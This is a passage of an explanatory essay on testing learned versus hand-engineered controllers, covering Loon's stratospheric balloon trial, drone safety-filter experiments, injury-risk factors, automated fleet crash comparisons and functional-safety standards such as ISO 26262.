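Comparing rates of rare violations still requires many real trials. In the reversal example, an 80% chance of detecting the real difference, 4% against 2.5%, at the 5% significance level would require about 2,200 separate real trials per controller. If SureSim saved a quarter of them, each controller would still need about 1,600. A team with 60 real trials can correct a large error in the average clearance, but it can't check a difference of 1 or 2 percentage points in the violation rate.

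### Balloons over the Pacific

Loon, an Alphabet company, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. A balloon can steer only by rising or sinking into a wind that blows the right way. Loon's engineers had spent years refining a hand-engineered controller called StationSeeker. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020), by a team from Loon and Google, describes a learned replacement and a flight trial comparing it with StationSeeker. The trial is old, but it is still an unusually direct test of whether an advantage in simulation carries over to the real world.

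*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes the flights. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had helped build StationSeeker, the existing controller. The learned controller was trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours and clearly beat StationSeeker in simulation. In July 2019, a balloon using the learned controller flew over Peru near one using StationSeeker, and stayed closer to its target throughout the test.

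The difference between one pair of balloons could have been luck, so the team ran a larger trial over the Pacific. For 39 days, a newer version of the learned controller tried to keep a group of balloons within 50 kilometres of a chosen point. The learned controller kept them in range more often than StationSeeker and used less power. StationSeeker tended to rush towards the target, overshoot and turn back, while the learned controller approached slowly and then drifted within range.

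The team chose a location where StationSeeker was known to do very well, so a weak baseline doesn't explain the result. Neighbouring balloons fly in similar weather, which gives some of the benefit of shared disturbances, though less as they drift apart. But the learned controller's nearly 3,000 flight hours came from only about three balloons in the air at a time, in one region and one season, and consecutive hours on the same balloon are far from independent.

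The size of the gain is less clear than its direction. *how to drive a balloon*, a news summary, says the balloon was on target "7 percent more often", which could mean a relative increase of 7% or a rise of 7 percentage points. If StationSeeker had been in range 70% of the time, the new figure would be about 75% under the first reading and 77% under the second.

The trial supports the claim that a controller that performs better than another in simulation can also perform better in flight. It provides little evidence about safety, because a balloon that drifts 60 kilometres from its target harms nobody. Loon had also wrapped the network in a separate safety layer, so the trial could not show how safe the network would have been without it.

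### A small drone in an artificial wind

*Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025) tested a safety filter on a 38-gram quadrotor. The planned route was a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres, but the drone had to stay at least 1 metre from a central point, so the filter had to keep overriding the route. A tower fan blew air at 18 kilometres per hour across part of the path.

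All the filters used a control barrier function. The fixed filter relied on a simple written model of the drone. Two adaptive filters also estimated the wind's effect with a formula a designer chose. The learned filters added a neural network to the written model. One learned during the flight from the latest 10 seconds of data, and the other was trained beforehand on 350 seconds of flight data.

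The next table compares the real flights with a simulation in which an invisible force alternately pulled a robot towards the forbidden region and pushed it away. Depth is the deepest intrusion, calculated from the average value of the barrier function at its lowest point. Each figure comes from ten trials.

| Filter | Simulated: time unsafe | Simulated: depth (m) | Real wind: time unsafe | Real wind: depth (m) |
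|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 44.7% | 0.51 | 31.1% | 0.19 |
| Adaptive, constant formula | 45.4% | 0.48 | 45.4% | 0.12 |
| Adaptive, formula using position | 49.7% | 0.35 | 47.2% | 0.12 |
| Learned during the run | 52.3% | 0.55 | 35.3% | 0.33 |
| Learned beforehand | 68.5% | 0.16 | 15.9% | 0.13 |

Whether the ranking transferred from simulation to real wind depends on the measure. Of the five, the filter that learned beforehand spent the most time unsafe in simulation and the least in real wind. The ranking by how far each went into the unsafe region was much the same in both, and the filter that learned during the run went furthest.

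Whether the simulated ranking matches the one in flight also depends on which simulation one chooses. In another of the team's simulations, where the force always pulled inwards, the filter that learned beforehand was never unsafe and the fixed one was unsafe 95.8% of the time, which is the same order as in the flight. Neither simulation was meant to forecast the flight. The simulated region was three times as wide as the real one, its force was smooth while the fan's air was turbulent, and the team retrained the networks for the real drone. So the reversal in the table doesn't measure model error, but it does show that a simulated ranking is a poor guide to the real one when the simulated disturbance has a different structure.

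The flights also showed mixed results for learning. Training the network beforehand halved the unsafe time compared with the fixed filter, but learning during the flight slightly increased it and took the drone much deeper into the forbidden region. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the time the network needs to learn, and the drone did settle closer to the boundary later on. But if the forbidden region contains a wall, the drone could crash in its first minute of learning.

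A change of setting can also change how learned controllers rank. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compares drone controllers trained with and without a safety filter. In simulation, training with the filter made commands up to 7.8% smoother than those of the smoothest alternative. On a real drone, it made them 7% rougher than those of the same kind of alternative. The researchers suggest that training with the filter had less to gain on the real drone because the flight path was simpler. This explanation is plausible but untested, and each controller flew only five times.

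### Scenarios missing from the test

Even a perfect simulator gives the wrong answer about deployment if its scenarios don't match those the controllers will face there. Publishing the violation rate for each condition lets operators weight the rates by how often they expect each condition to occur, as in the earlier gust example. This corrects the mismatch only for conditions included in the test.

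*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) defines an *open environment* as a setting, such as a public road, where nobody can list everything that may happen. A small share of unlisted scenarios can decide which controller is safer. Suppose the learned controller violates safety in 0.2% of listed scenarios and 50% of unlisted ones, while the hand-engineered controller does so in 0.5% and 10%. If only 1% of real runs are unlisted scenarios, the overall rates are about 0.70% for the learned controller and 0.60% for the hand-engineered one, so the hand-engineered controller is safer.

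There is some reason to worry more about such a gap with learned controllers. Hess and colleagues point out that these controllers' behaviour comes largely from training data, in which dangerous edge cases are rare and expensive to collect. But a written rule can also fail in a situation its author never imagined, and the invented rates above could just as well be reversed.

Engineers usually respond by restricting the machine to an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which it is meant to operate safely, such as dry roads below a certain speed. The comparison then needs to hold only inside that domain. This is a sound reply if the machine can tell when it is leaving the domain, so a fair comparison would test that ability as well. A controller that notices heavy rain too late will have to drive in it, so its performance in heavy rain still affects safety in deployment.

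Even studies of transfer tend to test conditions similar to those in the simulator's training data. *Interactive World Simulator* drew its starting positions from the same distribution as that data, so an operator can't infer from its high correlations what to expect in a new building.

### From a violation to an injury

Tests count violations because injuries are too rare and too hard to simulate. Hess and colleagues, following the industrial standards on functional safety, break the path to an injury into four factors. The rate of severe harm is

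R_HB × P_E|HB × P_C|E × P_S|C,

where R_HB is how often the machine behaves hazardously, P_E|HB the chance that this leads to a critical event, P_C|E the chance that nobody and nothing can bring that event under control, and P_S|C the chance that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm.

A simulator that counts violations usually measures the first factor and perhaps the second. If the later factors are the same for both controllers, they cancel in the ratio, and a controller with half the violations causes half the injuries. But those factors may differ, as in this invented comparison of two warehouse robots.

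| | Learned | Hand-engineered |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous behaviour per 1,000 hours | 2 | 4 |
| Chance that it becomes critical | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that nobody can control it | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of severe harm if uncontrolled | 5% | 5% |
| Severe injuries per million hours | 3 | 2 |

The learned robot makes half as many mistakes but causes 50% more injuries, because people can't anticipate its mistakes. The hand-engineered robot might always fail by creeping forward, which gives a worker time to step aside.

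In the quadrotor flights, the violations differed in kind. The filter that learned during the flight spent less time inside the forbidden region than either adaptive filter but went almost three times as deep. If the region were a safety margin around a person, the deep intrusions would matter most. Recording the depth, speed and warning time of each violation can show whether one controller's violations are typically worse, though it doesn't give an injury rate. If that controller's violations are less frequent and no worse on any of these measures, the premise is reasonable.

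### The system that goes into service

People seldom deploy exactly the controller they tested. Loon flew one version of its network over Peru and a later one over the Pacific. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had to adjust their safety filter to make it work on a real drone. Such a filter is designed to handle the largest error its model might make. The team measured errors of up to 0.1267 on the drone, in the units of the model's state, but there were many outliers, so they set the filter's error bound to 0.0515. They also allowed the filter to exceed the limits slightly, at a penalty, when it could find no other solution. These choices are sensible, but a proof that assumes the larger bound and strict limits no longer applies to the real drone.

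A small update can change a learned controller's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, so an advantage measured in simulation applies only to the version tested. A hand-engineered controller also needs retesting after a change, but an engineer can often predict which manoeuvres a new braking margin will affect. The practical answer is to rerun the whole shared test on every new version, which takes little effort in a simulator, and to repeat at least some of the real trials.

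The world can change while the software stays the same, which Hess and colleagues call *data drift*. A delivery robot trained before electric scooters became common may meet them every day a year later. Either controller may perform worse after such a change, but the simulated comparison can't show which one is affected more until someone adds scooters to the simulator.

Safety in deployment also depends on how operators respond. In the Überlingen mid-air collision, one crew did not follow its TCAS instruction. A supervisor who takes over from a robot twice a year, rather than ten times a day, may be out of practice and react too late. A controller with fewer violations in simulation can therefore lead to slower human responses in service, and only a trial with people can measure this effect.

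### What a fleet's crash record can't separate

Studying automated cars on public roads avoids several of these problems, because the traffic and the harm are real and the system studied is the one in service. A fleet's crash record is the best evidence of whether the fleet is safe, but it is much weaker evidence about the controller inside the cars.

A fleet's crash rate depends on its sensors, maps, maintenance, remote staff and choice of streets as well as its driving software. Suppose an automated fleet has 2 crashes per million miles in a city where human drivers have 4. If the fleet keeps to quieter streets, where humans also have 2, its cars are no safer than human drivers. Comparing crashes on the same streets, at the same hours and in the same weather removes much of the difference in driving conditions. People often don't report minor crashes, so counting only crashes of a given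 severity removes some of the difference in reporting.

Self-driving fleets are usually compared with human drivers. If a fleet with a learned planner crashes half as often as people do, that doesn't show whether a rule-based planner in the same cars would have crashed less. Comparing two companies' fleets doesn't show this either, because the companies differ in more than their planners.

A company could compare the two planners' safety on the road by assigning them at random to cars or days within one fleet, so that both had the same sensors, streets and staff. Loon did something similar with its balloons, but crashes are far rarer than the minutes out of range that Loon measured. If one planner had 2 crashes per million miles and the other had 1, each would have to drive about 24 million miles to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If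 the reduction were 20% instead of half, each would have to drive about 176 million miles. A company that updates its software every few weeks would have replaced both planners before the trial ended.

Analysts can instead reconstruct recorded crashes in a simulator and test whether another planner would have avoided them. This tests the planner in real situations, but it reintroduces model error because the other drivers' reactions to the new planner are simulated. Replaying only the old planner's crashes also biases the test towards the new one, just as scenarios found by searching for one controller's failures favour the other controller. The analysts would need to replay a random sample of uneventful miles as well.

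### A limit instead of a ranking

According to Hess and colleagues, functional-safety standards require a developer to demonstrate that risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. A comparison between controllers can't demonstrate this by itself. The main general standard is IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 apply to road vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with faults, and ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but are still not good enough. In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 sets the procedures for approving automated driving systems.

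An acceptable level is an absolute limit, so a simulator that only ranks controllers correctly can't show compliance. If the limit is one violation in 1,000 runs, a learned controller that violates safety in 1% of runs fails, even if the hand-engineered one does so in 2%. The developer needs the real rate, and so must estimate e_L on its own, rather than rely on errors that can cancel in a comparison. The robot studies show how uncertain this estimate is, since simulated success rates were too low in *DREAM* and slightly too high in *Interactive World Simulator*.

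A simulated ranking of two controllers is more useful when the older one has a long service record. If its failure rate in service is known and acceptable, the developer only has to show that the new controller is no worse, as with ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS. A developer whose hand-engineered baseline exists only in the simulator doesn't have this option.

Hess and colleagues argue that testing alone can't demonstrate acceptable risk in an open environment, because the dangerous scenarios are too rare and too varied. They recommend adding a safety filter, backed by a mathematical proof, that limits the harm a learned controller can do, whatever it has learned. The proof leaves less for testing to establish, but it depends on a model of the machine and a bound on that model's error, which someone has to check against the real machine.

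The European regulation and the two road standards also require the vehicle to detect when it is approaching or leaving its operational design domain and to start a controlled fallback, such as stopping in a safe place. A shared test in which every scenario lies well inside the domain provides no evidence about whether either controller can do this.
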